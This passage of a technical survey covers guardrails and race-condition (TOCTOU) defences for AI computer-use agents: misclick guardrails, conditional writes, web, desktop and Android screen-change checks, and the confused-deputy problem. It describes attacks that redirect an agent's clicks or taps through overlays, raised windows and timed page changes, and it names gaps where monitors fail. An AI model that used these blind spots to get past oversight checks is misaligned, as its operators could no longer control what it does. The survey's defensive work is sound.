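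A false-block rate of 11.2% is high for an agent that clicks many times per task. Over 30 correct clicks, the guardrail would stop three or four on average. If its errors are independent, the chance that it would stop none is 0.888³⁰, or about 3%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.35% for a 30-click task to have a 90% chance of finishing without a false block. The errors may well not be independent, because the accuracy of the image channel alone ranged from 75% in Premiere, Blender and PowerPoint to 98% in Photoshop. Some tasks would therefore have few false blocks and others many.

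The test's mix of cases also makes the guardrail look better than it would in normal use. Three-quarters of the clicks in the test were wrong, whereas a current model gets most of its clicks right. If 7% of clicks were wrong, which is roughly Astra's miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro, then in 1,000 clicks the guardrail would stop 61 of the 70 wrong ones and 104 of the 930 correct ones. Nearly two-thirds of the clicks it stopped would therefore be correct.

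Real misclicks may also be harder to catch than simulated ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results in some applications to correct elements that resemble "random crops", which suggests that many of the simulated errors were at random places on the screen. Zhang and colleagues found that real errors mostly land on other elements, and a wrong button looks much more like a right one than a random patch of screen does.

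### Why a dangerous target is not the same as a wrong one

The image channel compares the element under the click with stored pictures, and the text channel checks only the agent's reason for the click. Neither compares that element with the one the agent meant to click. That comparison matters because a click on "Delete" may be what the user asked for, and a click on "Save" may overwrite the wrong document.

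In smaller tests, Liu and colleagues recreated 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use. The guardrail blocked all seven harmful clicks, but by the researchers' own assessment only one was a wrong target, a click on "Install Now" where the agent had meant "Cancel". It blocked the other six because it classes those kinds of button as dangerous. It also blocked two of the six safe clicks, one that sent a legitimate email and one that deleted something the user wanted deleted. The researchers consider these two false blocks unavoidable for a check that examines only the button, since the button looks the same whether the click is harmful or safe.

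In another test, all the buttons were the same neutral grey. The image channel caught none of the ten dangerous clicks and the text channel caught all ten, but the stated reasons were ones like "Sending stolen API keys to external server". An agent that misclicks gives no such reason. If it means to review an invoice but hits "Pay now", it will say it is reviewing an invoice. The text channel caught 34 additional errors in the 1,040-case test, but this gain may not carry over to real misclicks, because the agent states the same reason whether or not it hits the target.

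The researchers' demonstration dashboard for security staff allows an error that both channels would miss. The guardrail classed correct clicks on "Acknowledge Alert", "Escalate to Tier 2" and "Isolate Node" as normal, and stopped clicks on a restricted button that resets credentials. If an agent meant to acknowledge an alert but clicked "Isolate Node" instead, both its reason and the button would look normal, so the click would go through.

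Catching that error requires comparing the element the agent intends to click with the one the click will activate, so the agent would have to name its intended element. For web pages, a harness might use a probe like the one Yuan and colleagues built for grading. The probe intercepts the request that a click produces and records its address and the names of any form fields, which describe the action far better than two coordinates do. Some clicks only change the visible page and send no request, so the harness would need another source of information for those.

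## Records and files that change between the check and the action

An agent can identify the right record, read it correctly and still do damage if someone changes the record before the agent's command runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) bug and have dealt with it for decades. Agents are prone to it because they may spend seconds reasoning, or hours waiting for a person's approval, between reading a record and acting on it.

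### The Unix file race

The best-known TOCTOU bug concerns files on Unix systems. Some Unix programs run with more privileges than the person who starts them. A printing program, for example, may need to write to a queue that ordinary users can't touch, so it runs with the right to open any file. But it must not print a file the user isn't allowed to read. In 1979 Unix gained a function, access(), to check this. The program calls access() to check whether the user may read the file at a given path, and if so, it calls open() on the same path.

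A program can check a harmless file and then open a protected one if someone redirects the path between the two calls. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) trace the fault to the difference between a path, which users can redirect to another file, and an inode, the system's own record, which identifies the file itself.

One remedy is to combine the check and the use, so that the operating system tests the user's permission as part of opening the file. The other is to open the file once and do everything else through the resulting file descriptor, a handle that keeps pointing to the same file even if the path changes. The file's contents can still change, though.

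### Why repeated checks failed

Neither remedy was convenient in 2004, because Unix systems differed in how a program could give up its privileges. Dean and Hu asked whether a series of ordinary checks could work instead, and proved that none could if the attacker can win every race. The attacker puts the permitted file in place just before each check and the protected file in place just after it. Every check then passes and every open() reaches the same protected file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect. They note that the proof applies to any system that cannot check a thing and acquire it in a single step.

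They then proposed making the attacker win many races in a row. After the first check and open, the program repeats the pair k more times and confirms that it has opened the same file each time. The attacker has to switch files between every two calls, which means winning 2k + 1 races. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability p²ᵏ⁺¹. The highest p they measured was about 0.12, on a machine with several processors. At that rate, with the suggested k of 7, the attacker would win all 15 races with probability 0.12¹⁵, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

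Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) replied in a paper with the same main title. With k at 7, their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. Even with k at 100, it succeeded in between 22 and 100 trials, depending on the system. They slowed the program down during each call and detected when the call had begun, so the races were no longer independent and p was close to 1. Randomising the order of the calls did not make the scheme secure either.

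Borisov and colleagues recommend a solution that uses both remedies. The program starts a second process, which gives up the extra privileges and opens the file with only the user's rights, so the operating system does the checking. The second process then passes the file descriptor back to the first. On their Linux machine this took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls and 30 for the repeated checks.

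### The gap between two tool calls

An agent's check is usually an earlier tool call that read a value. *CoAgent* (2026), a study of agents that work on shared data, points out that this value stays in the model's context after the real one changes, unless the harness reads it again or sends the agent a message about the change.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of TOCTOU bugs in these agents. They took 66 tasks that each needed at least two tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. They labelled a task as exposed if an early call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed. By this standard, 56 of the tasks were exposed.

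They tested three defences on an agent running GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the prompt.** A model reworded each request to encourage checking at the moment of action, for example "open file X, but only if it exists at the time of access". The number of exposed plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Detecting risky pairs of calls.** GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and labelled every pair that could form a check followed by a use. A monitor then watched for those pairs. It found 25% of the exposed tasks when it followed the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% when it followed the agent's own calls.
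- **Fusing two tools.** When the monitor found a risky pair, the harness replaced the second call with a single tool that performed both operations. In the Slack tasks, the average gap between the two fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

The paper's main result is that the three defences together reduced executed runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of 66 tasks to about five. These figures probably count only the runs that the monitor flagged. They can't count all the exposed runs, since the hand labels put those at 53 to 55, or more than 80%. The monitor's 14% detection rate also comes to about eight tasks, and its area under the curve of 0.57 is what a yes-or-no detector gets if it flags 14% of exposed tasks and no safe ones. If so, the main result means only that the monitor, which misses about six in seven exposed tasks, flagged about three fewer tasks.

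Lilienthal and Hong measured exposure, not successful attacks. Nobody changed a file or message between the check and the action, so their figures do not show how often an agent would have acted wrongly.

The shorter gap between check and action also protects less than it seems to, because the agent may have based its decision on an older reading. In one of their logged examples, the agent had to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. It listed the channels, read the messages and wrote its reply. The harness swapped in the fused tool only after that, and the tool listed the channels again and sent the reply. The reply still relied on the messages the agent had read earlier, and the model had no chance to use the new list. Fusing two tools helps only if the fused tool compares the new reading with the one the agent used to decide, and stops when they differ.

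Little other research exists. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, only two of which concern TOCTOU bugs, and one of those is the study described above.

### How far a late re-check helps

A harness can read the record again just before it writes. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well this works. They built 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file, and had other programs change the data while simulated agents paused to think.

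In the busiest setting the researchers highlight, with 16 other writers and a 0.3-second pause, writing without a check was unsafe in 66% of attempts. With a fresh read and a check immediately before the write, the rate was at most 0.2% in every setting. But when the researchers timed each change to fall between that last read and the write, the check stopped none of the harmful writes.

This fits the Unix story. A late re-check protects well against accidental changes, because few of them happen to land in a gap of less than a millisecond, but it does little to stop someone who can time the change. A harness that calls a remote service over the internet leaves a much longer gap than one running beside its own database, so accidental changes will get through more often.

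### Conditional writes

A conditional write closes the gap because the server makes the change only if the object is still in the version or state the caller names. Processors have long had such an operation, compare-and-swap, which replaces a value only if it equals an expected value. A database can do the same with a version number that goes up at every edit. The command to update a row includes the condition that the version is still, for example, 7, and if it isn't, the database changes no rows.

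A web server can attach an entity tag, or ETag, to the data it returns. The tag is a short string, such as a version number or a hash, that identifies one version of the data. When a client requests a change to the data, it sends the tag back in the If-Match header. *If-Match*, a reference page on http.dev, describes the header's main use as preventing the "lost update" problem, in which two clients edit copies of the same data and the second to save erases the first one's changes.

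Suppose a user asks an agent to take 10% off invoice 2041:

1. The agent reads the invoice. The server returns a total of £1,200 and the tag "7", and the harness stores the tag with the invoice number.
2. The agent calculates a new total of £1,080.
3. Meanwhile, a colleague adds £300 for delivery. The total is now £1,500 and the version is 8.
4. The harness sends the agent's change with If-Match set to "7".
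5. The server compares "7" with "8", changes nothing and returns the error 412, "Precondition Failed".
6. The harness reads the invoice again and shows it to the model, which calculates £1,350. The harness sends this with the tag "8", and the server accepts it.

Without the condition, the server would have accepted £1,080 and the company would have lost the delivery charge from the total.

The server must do the comparison and the change as one step. If it compares the tags first and saves the data afterwards, two clients can both pass the comparison before either change is saved, so the race condition remains inside the server. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) explicitly requires this single step of every program that can change the data, including background jobs and administrators' tools. It also requires servers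 to reject, with error 428, any update that names no version, so that a client cannot skip the check by leaving out the header. The proposal is one person's draft and not a standard, but its basic mode uses only existing HTTP features.

### Keeping the version number away from the model

In step 1 the harness stored the tag. The model could instead have copied the version number into its tool call, but models sometimes copy it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models both ways. They found that 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied the version, and none did when the harness supplied it.

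Nearly all of the unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had read. If it read version 7 but wrote 8, and someone then changed the record to version 8, the numbers matched and the outdated write went through. Qwen and Gemma models miscopied the number in at most 1.1% of proposals. Frontier models probably copy well too, but the harness already has the number, so there is no reason to rely on them to copy it. Random-looking version tags would also help, because a model is very unlikely to guess the next one.

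What the harness tells the model after a refusal matters as well. An agent that simply resends £1,080 with the new tag "8" will succeed, and the total will be wrong. Zheng and colleagues looked at refusals where repeating the action could not be safe, and counted how often four small models tried to repeat it:

| What the model received after the refusal | Repeated the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Notice that the version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
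| The same notice, with the current record | 26.6% |
| Notice that a required condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

### Changes that do not matter

A version check refuses the write after any change to the record, including harmless ones. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. The refund is still fine if the limit falls to £90 in the meantime or the customer's display name changes, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker issues the refund first. All four changes produce a new version of something the agent read.

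Alternatively, the server can test the facts that the action depends on. For example, it could allow a refund only if the order has no refund yet and the amount is within the limit. Zheng and colleagues compared this approach with two kinds of version check, one using the record's own version and the other using a counter that advanced when anything in the main test data changed. They also tested five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval.

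| What the database tested | Unsafe writes in the main test | Harmless changes that caused a false block | Unlisted hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall change counter | 0 | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Version of the record | 0 | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Stated conditions | 0 | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The 80% follows from the design of the test, because four of the five kinds of harmless change altered the record itself, and a version check blocks the action after any such change. It is therefore a poor guide to real workloads. In the busiest timed runs, false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless edits rose from 10% to 70%. A company could estimate its own false-block rate from its edit history before choosing a check.

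The last column shows the drawback of checking stated conditions, the more permissive test. Stated conditions protect only against what somebody thought to write down, whereas a version check also catches unforeseen changes to the record. For a deletion, which may be irreversible, an unnecessary refusal usually does less harm than a forgotten condition. Stated conditions make more sense for frequent, reversible edits, such as updating a ticket that many people comment on. Computing time hardly affects the choice, since the median time for either check was under 0.2 milliseconds.

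Lyu and colleagues built a system, ATR, that combines the two. When a version changes, ATR tests the conditions that the change could affect, and the agent keeps its plan if they still hold. ATR gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs, but these repeated 15 cases whose rules the researchers had written themselves. The result shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that developers or models will list the right conditions for a real task.

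A harness could also lock the record before the agent reads it, so nobody else can change it until the agent has finished. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends this where wasting a model call is worse than keeping other agents out. Locking works much better for agents that share a work queue than for records that people edit, since people might have to wait while an agent reasons or while its request sits in somebody's inbox.

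### The current version of the wrong record

A conditional write checks whether the target has changed, not whether it is the right target. If the agent confuses two customers called Alex, then reads and edits the wrong one's invoice, the server accepts the change because the version is current. A version check would probably have let the PocketOS deletion through for the same reason.

A harness can catch one kind of wrong target this way, which occurs when an agent sometimes reads the right record but then puts another identifier in its call. If the harness stores each tag with the record it came from, it will have no tag for a record the agent never read, and it can refuse the call. The harness must not apply one record's tag to another. With simple version numbers, invoices 2041 and 2014 may both be at version 7, so a tag from the first would pass on the second. Jurkovikj's draft forbids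 such reuse.

### Conditions that depend on several records

In Lyu and colleagues' example, the refund limit is stored in a policy record, not in the order. A conditional write on the order will succeed even if the limit has just fallen to £50, because the order's version hasn't changed.

Several systems from 2026 keep track of everything the agent has read. *S-Bus* (2026) reconstructs the list of records read from the agent's web requests, and cancels a write if any of them has since changed. STORM, described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tracks what coding agents read in a shared folder. Each file has a version number, and STORM rejects an edit if the agent's version of the target file, or of any other file it has read, is out of date. It then returns the target file's current content, the differences and a list of the other outdated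 files.

On a benchmark where agents write software libraries, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of tests per library. Teams whose prompts only told them to keep to their own files passed 65.4%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. STORM also had agents leave comments explaining their intentions, so the version check may not account for all of the improvement. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single agent had a slightly higher average per library than teams using STORM, although the teams passed more tests in total.

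Tracking reads cannot detect a relevant record that did not exist when the agent looked. It may also miss agents that only read. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, one agent wrote a ticket, a second read it and passed on a decision, and the first then changed the ticket. The system validated only writes, so it never checked the second agent's step. This happened in 3% of the sessions in which an agent had that read-only role.

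Zheng and colleagues give an example of the first blind spot, in which an agent is allowed to delete a file only if no job refers to it, but the references are in another table. All three checks in their comparison allowed the deletion after a new reference appeared. Adding a search of the other table to the delete command stopped the deletion when the reference was already saved, but not when another program was saving one at the same moment. In that case the database searched an earlier snapshot, and all 100 trials ended with a deleted file that a job still needed. The problem disappeared only when both programs had to lock the file's row before doing anything. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds, but every program that creates references must do it, and a harness cannot make software it doesn't control do so.

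### Services that ignore the condition

Conditional writes are common in infrastructure. Zheng and colleagues mention Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and Amazon's DynamoDB database. Support is less dependable in ordinary web services. Under the HTTP standard, a server must evaluate the If-Match header before acting. But when a Microsoft engineer asked whether this obliges servers to do so, Thomson (2025) replied on the HTTP working group's mailing list that support is optional and that most resources never check for the header. API Evangelist's *If-Match* lists 76 providers that declare the header in a catalogue of published interface descriptions. It gives no total number of providers, so the share is unknown, and some services may support the header without declaring it.

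A server that ignores If-Match makes the change and reports success, which looks the same as a passed check. Developers should therefore test each service before relying on it. They can create a disposable record, change it, and then send an update with the old tag. If the update succeeds, the service ignores If-Match.

Software around the agent can only partly make up for this. *Atomix* (2026) holds back the effects of tool calls until a transaction is ready to commit, which helps when several agents share the same resources. But no such layer can control a person who edits the record through another program. A harness can re-read the record just before writing, though this leaves a short gap in which the record could change. For irreversible actions, Lyu and colleagues consider even that gap too risky, and ATR blocks the action by default if the service can't check the relevant versions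 itself.

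## Web pages and desktops that change before the click lands

A click on a web page usually carries no version number for the server to compare, and the page keeps changing after it first appears, as advertisements load, prices refresh and notices slide in. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page. The page first shows an area to click to continue reading. Moments later, an advertisement loads over part of that area. An agent that looked before the advertisement loaded but clicks afterwards ends up on an advertising page.

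A person would usually notice the change, because people keep watching the screen while they decide. An agent works from one snapshot, and its model typically needs 5 to 15 seconds to choose each step. If the screen changes in that time and the click lands on the wrong thing, the agent still chose the right place in its snapshot, so the mistake is not a grounding error.

### When the same action reaches a different target

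Jiang and colleagues define the fault formally. Let S be the state of the page when the harness captures it for the model, and S′ its state when the action arrives. Bind(a, S) is the element or value that action a refers to in state S. The agent is vulnerable when

S ≠ S′ and Bind(a, S) ≠ Bind(a, S′).

The first condition is redundant, because an action can't refer to two different things in the same state. The second condition separates changes that matter from those that don't. Half the page can change without harm if the click still reaches the same link. In the Forbes example, the click refers to the article in S and to the advertisement in S′.

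The researchers distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Layout.** A user asks for a summary of an article. After the agent has looked at the page, a subscription pop-up appears over the link to the article, and the click lands on the pop-up's button.
- **Values.** A user wants a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The price is $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent gets no later warning.
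- **Expiry.** An agent has to log in with a one-time password, which expires before the agent submits it. The site rejects the password and issues another. If the agent always takes longer than the password lasts, it can repeat this indefinitely.

The definition fits layout changes best. In the ticket example, the click still reaches the same Buy button, and in the password example, the agent types into the same box. To cover these cases, "binding" has to include the facts that made the action right, such as the price or the password's validity. A check that only compares the element under the click will miss the change in both examples.

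### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb to test for the fault. It is a set of nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule, each with a rule for scoring the outcome. They added five tests on real sites: rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheet that several people edit at once. Ten popular open-source agents attempted all 14 cases.

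Every agent failed every case that involved changed values or expiry. Seven agents also failed all five layout cases, which brings the total to 125 failures in 140 combinations of agent and case. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) failed none of them.

These three act on page elements instead of coordinates. The model names an element from the page's code, and the browser finds it when the action runs. If a pop-up has appeared, the action still goes to the article link. If the link has disappeared, the action usually fails without hitting anything else. How the model acts matters more than what it reads, since Midscene also reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

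The study shows that agents can fail in this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers chose when the pages built for the study would change. In two of the tests on real sites, agents had to report a price that updates every few seconds. An agent failed if its answer was already out of date, which is hard to avoid after several seconds of reasoning.

There is little evidence on how often a screen changes before an agent's click lands. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen evidence that did not exist, was out of date or did not belong to the live target. Outdated evidence alone must account for less than that, and the figure is a share of failures, not of all actions.

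### Logging changes while the model plans

Jiang and colleagues propose a check that they call pre-execution validation:

1. The harness captures the page and attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. One records added or removed elements, changed text, and changes to attributes such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
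2. The monitors run while the model plans.
3. Just before the action, the harness reads the log.
4. If the log is empty, the action runs. If it contains any change, the harness aborts the action and alerts the user.

They added the check to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. A case counted as triggered if the agent went wrong even once. All 14 cases were triggered without the check, and none were with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

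The researchers also tried instructing the agent in the prompt to be cautious about page updates. This made no difference because the model still couldn't see changes made after its snapshot.

The fall from 100% to 0% doesn't show that the agent completed its tasks, because the measure is the share of cases that went wrong. An agent that never acted would also score 0%. On Yahoo Finance, the quote changes every few seconds during market hours, so the log will rarely be empty when the model finishes planning. If a password has expired, the check stops the agent from submitting it, but the user is still not logged in.

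### How often harmless activity would stop the agent

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and moving widgets can cause needless aborts, but they did not measure how often this happens. For a rough estimate, suppose harmless changes arrive at random, on average once every m seconds, and the model plans for 10 seconds. The chance that the log is still empty is e^(−10/m), and the average number of attempts before an action goes through is 1 divided by that chance.

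| Average time between harmless changes | Actions stopped | Attempts needed per action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3% | 1.03 |
| 1 minute | 15% | 1.2 |
| 30 seconds | 28% | 1.4 |
| 10 seconds | 63% | 2.7 |
| 5 seconds | 86% | 7.4 |

Real pages change less randomly than this. If a banner changes every five seconds, the check would block every action, while a simple form may not change for minutes after it loads. The false-block rate will therefore depend heavily on the site, so a company would have to measure it on the sites its agents use.

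A narrower check could ignore any change that affects neither the target nor the facts behind the decision, so the harness would stop fewer harmless actions. But, like stated conditions on a database record, this check would miss a change to any fact that nobody had listed.

The log can also miss some changes. The monitors cover embedded frames from the same site but not those from other sites, where many advertisements and payment forms run. A stylesheet animation may slide an element across the screen without changing the page's code or the element's size, so both monitors could miss the movement.

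### The remaining 0.13 seconds

After reading the log, the harness sends the click as a separate command. This leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which the page can still change. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues estimate how likely a hostile page is to change during that gap. They assume that planning takes between a and b seconds, with all times equally likely, and that the gap lasts w seconds. If w is shorter than the range, a single well-timed change falls within the gap with probability w/(b − a).

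The researchers estimated that planning takes 10 to 15 seconds. Dividing the 0.13-second gap by that 5-second range gives a predicted 26 hits in 1,000 attempts. In their trials, a change at exactly 13 seconds hit the gap 2 times in 1,000, and a change at a random time within the range hit it 3 times in 1,000, both about a tenth of the prediction. Planning times may have varied more than the researchers assumed, or the part of the gap that matters may be shorter than 0.13 seconds.

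A gap this short is a minor concern for accidental changes. The evidence on deliberate changes is weaker, because the pages in these trials timed their changes without being able to detect an approaching click. Borisov and colleagues defeated repeated file checks by detecting when each call had begun, and the trials don't show how well the browser check would work against a page with a similar ability to detect clicks.

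### What to do after stopping a click

After an abort, the agent can take a new screenshot and run the model again, which works if the page then stays still. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested this on simulated tasks in which an agent had to click a balloon or type a login code that changed while the model was running. It compared three responses: keeping the original action, rerunning the model on a newer screenshot, and correcting only the coordinates or code in the pending action. The table shows the successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model.

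| What changed | Kept the action | Ran the model again | Corrected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifting at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifting at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifting at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumping once, then still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code replaced once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click would have hit it every time, but calling the model again in response to the movement took so long that every trial failed. The second call added up to 6.1 seconds, while a correction took about 0.001 seconds.

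The correction was so fast because Chen and Wang wrote a separate routine for each kind of task. A general-purpose harness doesn't have a routine for every button on the web, but agents that act on page elements still get much of the same benefit because the browser looks up the element's current position.

A harness can safely correct an action only if the agent should still do the same thing. In one task, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, so the agent needed to decide again. Likewise, a harness should not change a purchase from $500 to $700 without checking with the model or the user.

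Some failures happen because the agent is too slow. A check before the click can't prevent these, though it can stop a late click from landing on something else. In one test, a notification disappeared after 4 seconds and the agent needed 5.3 seconds to respond, so it failed every trial even though it always chose the right target.

### Comparing screenshots of a whole desktop

A monitor inside a web page cannot detect a system notification or another program's window. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) designed a check for agents that control an entire desktop. Xu first measured the gap between screenshot and action while Claude Opus 4.6 carried out ten tasks on an Ubuntu machine. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

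Just before each click, the check takes a second screenshot and makes three comparisons. Any one of them can stop the click:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click in the two screenshots. It stops the click if their structural similarity, a standard measure on which identical images score 1, is below 0.92.
- It compares the rest of the screen, and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
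- It compares the lists of open windows, and stops the click if a new window's title contains a word such as "alert" or "security".

Together these take less than 0.1 seconds. Xu decided against asking a model to look again, because that would take about 5 seconds and nearly double the time each step takes.

Xu tested the check against five changes, each made one second after the first screenshot. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.6.

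| What appeared | Clicks it captured without the check | Trials the check stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Small banner in a corner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Dialog box in the centre | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Window covering the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Window raised over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Invisible element over the web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

The check stopped all 180 visible manipulations, but half of them were banners and dialog boxes, which captured no clicks even when the check was off. Stopping them may be prudent, since a dialog box can block the agent's work. However, the check would probably stop a harmless chat notification too. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the 0.2% limit is about 4,150 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide, and most pop-ups are larger than that.

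The invisible element left the two screenshots identical, so no image comparison could have detected it. The check stopped only one trial, and that was a coincidence caused by an unrelated browser animation.

The raised window captured 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, but only because those models clicked lower on the screen than Claude and often missed the window. Xu notes that an attacker could move the window to where they click, so the lower rates do not make these models safer in practice.

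Xu also ran 30 harmless trials, and the check stopped none of them. This is weak evidence of a low false-block rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false blocks in 30 trials is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a true rate of false blocks of up to 9.5%. At that rate, only one in 20 tasks with 30 clicks would finish without a false block.

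The trials with the invisible element give some further evidence, because nothing on the screen should have changed during them. For each of the three models, the check stopped one of these 45 trials because of stray animation. At that rate, a task with 30 clicks would have a 49% chance of at least one false block (1 − (44/45)³⁰). Xu set the limits using a clean test desktop, and an office computer running email, chat and video would probably have more stray animation.

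### Taps on a phone

Phones have the same problem. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied six open-source agents in *Mind the Gap: Action Rebinding Attacks against Android GUI Agents*, first released as *Zero-Permission Manipulation*. The agents' average time between looking at the screen and tapping it ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. The screen can change by accident in that time, as when a call comes in while an agent is about to send a message and the tap answers the phone. An attacker can also change it deliberately, using an app with no sensitive permissions to bring another app to the front so that the tap lands there. In the tests, this redirected single taps every time.

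Android delivers a tap to whatever is at the tapped point on the screen, and the agents did not check which app would receive it. Qian and colleagues did not test a defence, but a harness could record which app is in front when it takes the screenshot and check that the same app is still in front just before the tap. This would detect a switch between apps, though not a change within one.

Confirmation dialogs are a less reliable safeguard. Agents refused an unexpected request to confirm a deletion in 59 of 60 trials. But they accepted it in 34 of 60 when an earlier screen in the hostile app had made the request seem like part of the task.

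### A click that carries a precondition

Jiang and colleagues trace the remaining gap to the browser, which doesn't let an outside agent check a page and act on it in a single step. They suggest two new browser functions. One would briefly freeze a small region around the target. The other would let an agent send a click with a precondition, such as the target's identity, its position or a digest of its attributes. As with a conditional write to a record, the browser would click only if the precondition still held, and would otherwise return an error so that the agent could look again.

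A limited version already exists. Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, has published code for an agent built into the browser, and that code includes a TOCTOU check. For a click at a point on the screen, it works roughly like this:

1. The browser keeps the last description of the page that it gave the agent, including which element was where.
2. It looks up the element that was at that point, and confirms that the point still belongs to the same frame of the page.
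3. It finds the element that would receive the click now.
4. If this is neither the recorded element nor a part of it, the browser can refuse the click and return an error.

When the agent names an element instead of a point, Chromium's click code checks whether something else covers the place it would click. It also refuses to click form controls that the site has disabled.

This check should catch the Forbes advertisement. It should also catch an invisible element like Xu's, because it tests which element would receive the click, not how the screen looks. It would not catch the ticket price rising to $700, since the Buy button is still the same element, and it would catch an expired password only if the site disabled the button. The last two kinds of change also defeated the agents acting on page elements.

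The check doesn't always stop the action. Several of the refusals depend on a setting in Chromium's code. With that setting off, the browser logs the mismatch and clicks anyway. It also clicks if it has no record of what the agent saw at that point.

The check can also block a valid click, because for a named element the browser tests only one point, normally the centre. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* describes a similar test in the web agent LaVague that rejected a control because something covered its centre, although other parts were still clickable.

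Chrome's check is internal to the browser and has a fixed precondition, so an outside agent can't use it to send its own condition, such as "only if the price is $600 or less". No browser or web standard appears to let agents do this yet. Even if one did, the browser could only test the price on the page, which may be out of date. The seller's server has the current price, so it is safer for the agent to send the most the user will pay with the purchase request, and for the server to reject the request if the ticket costs more.

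## The right target under the wrong person's authority

A harness can confirm that an agent is about to open the right record, and that the record hasn't changed since the agent read it. The action may still be wrong, because the person who asked for it may not be allowed to open that record. Agents often use credentials from their operator, which can give far more access than any single user has. When a database receives a valid credential from an agent, the credential doesn't show who made the request.

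### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy calls his account of it "nearly true", with only inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The directory also contained two files: STAT, which held statistics on how people used the programming language, and BILL, which held the company's billing records. The compiler had to update STAT, so Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

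Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had permission to write to BILL only because it needed to write to STAT. Hardy says it "serves two masters". The user gave it authority to write debugging output, and Tymshare gave it authority to write statistics. But its request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use.

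Hardy rejects several obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want it there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a way for a program to choose between its two authorities. This would have prevented the accident, but some programs soon needed more than two, and programs also needed permission for things other than files.

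### References that carry their own permission

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and lets its holder use it. The compiler would write statistics using its own capability for STAT, and debugging output using a capability for the output file that it receives from the user. A user without a capability for BILL would have none to pass on, and couldn't make the compiler write to BILL by typing the file's name.

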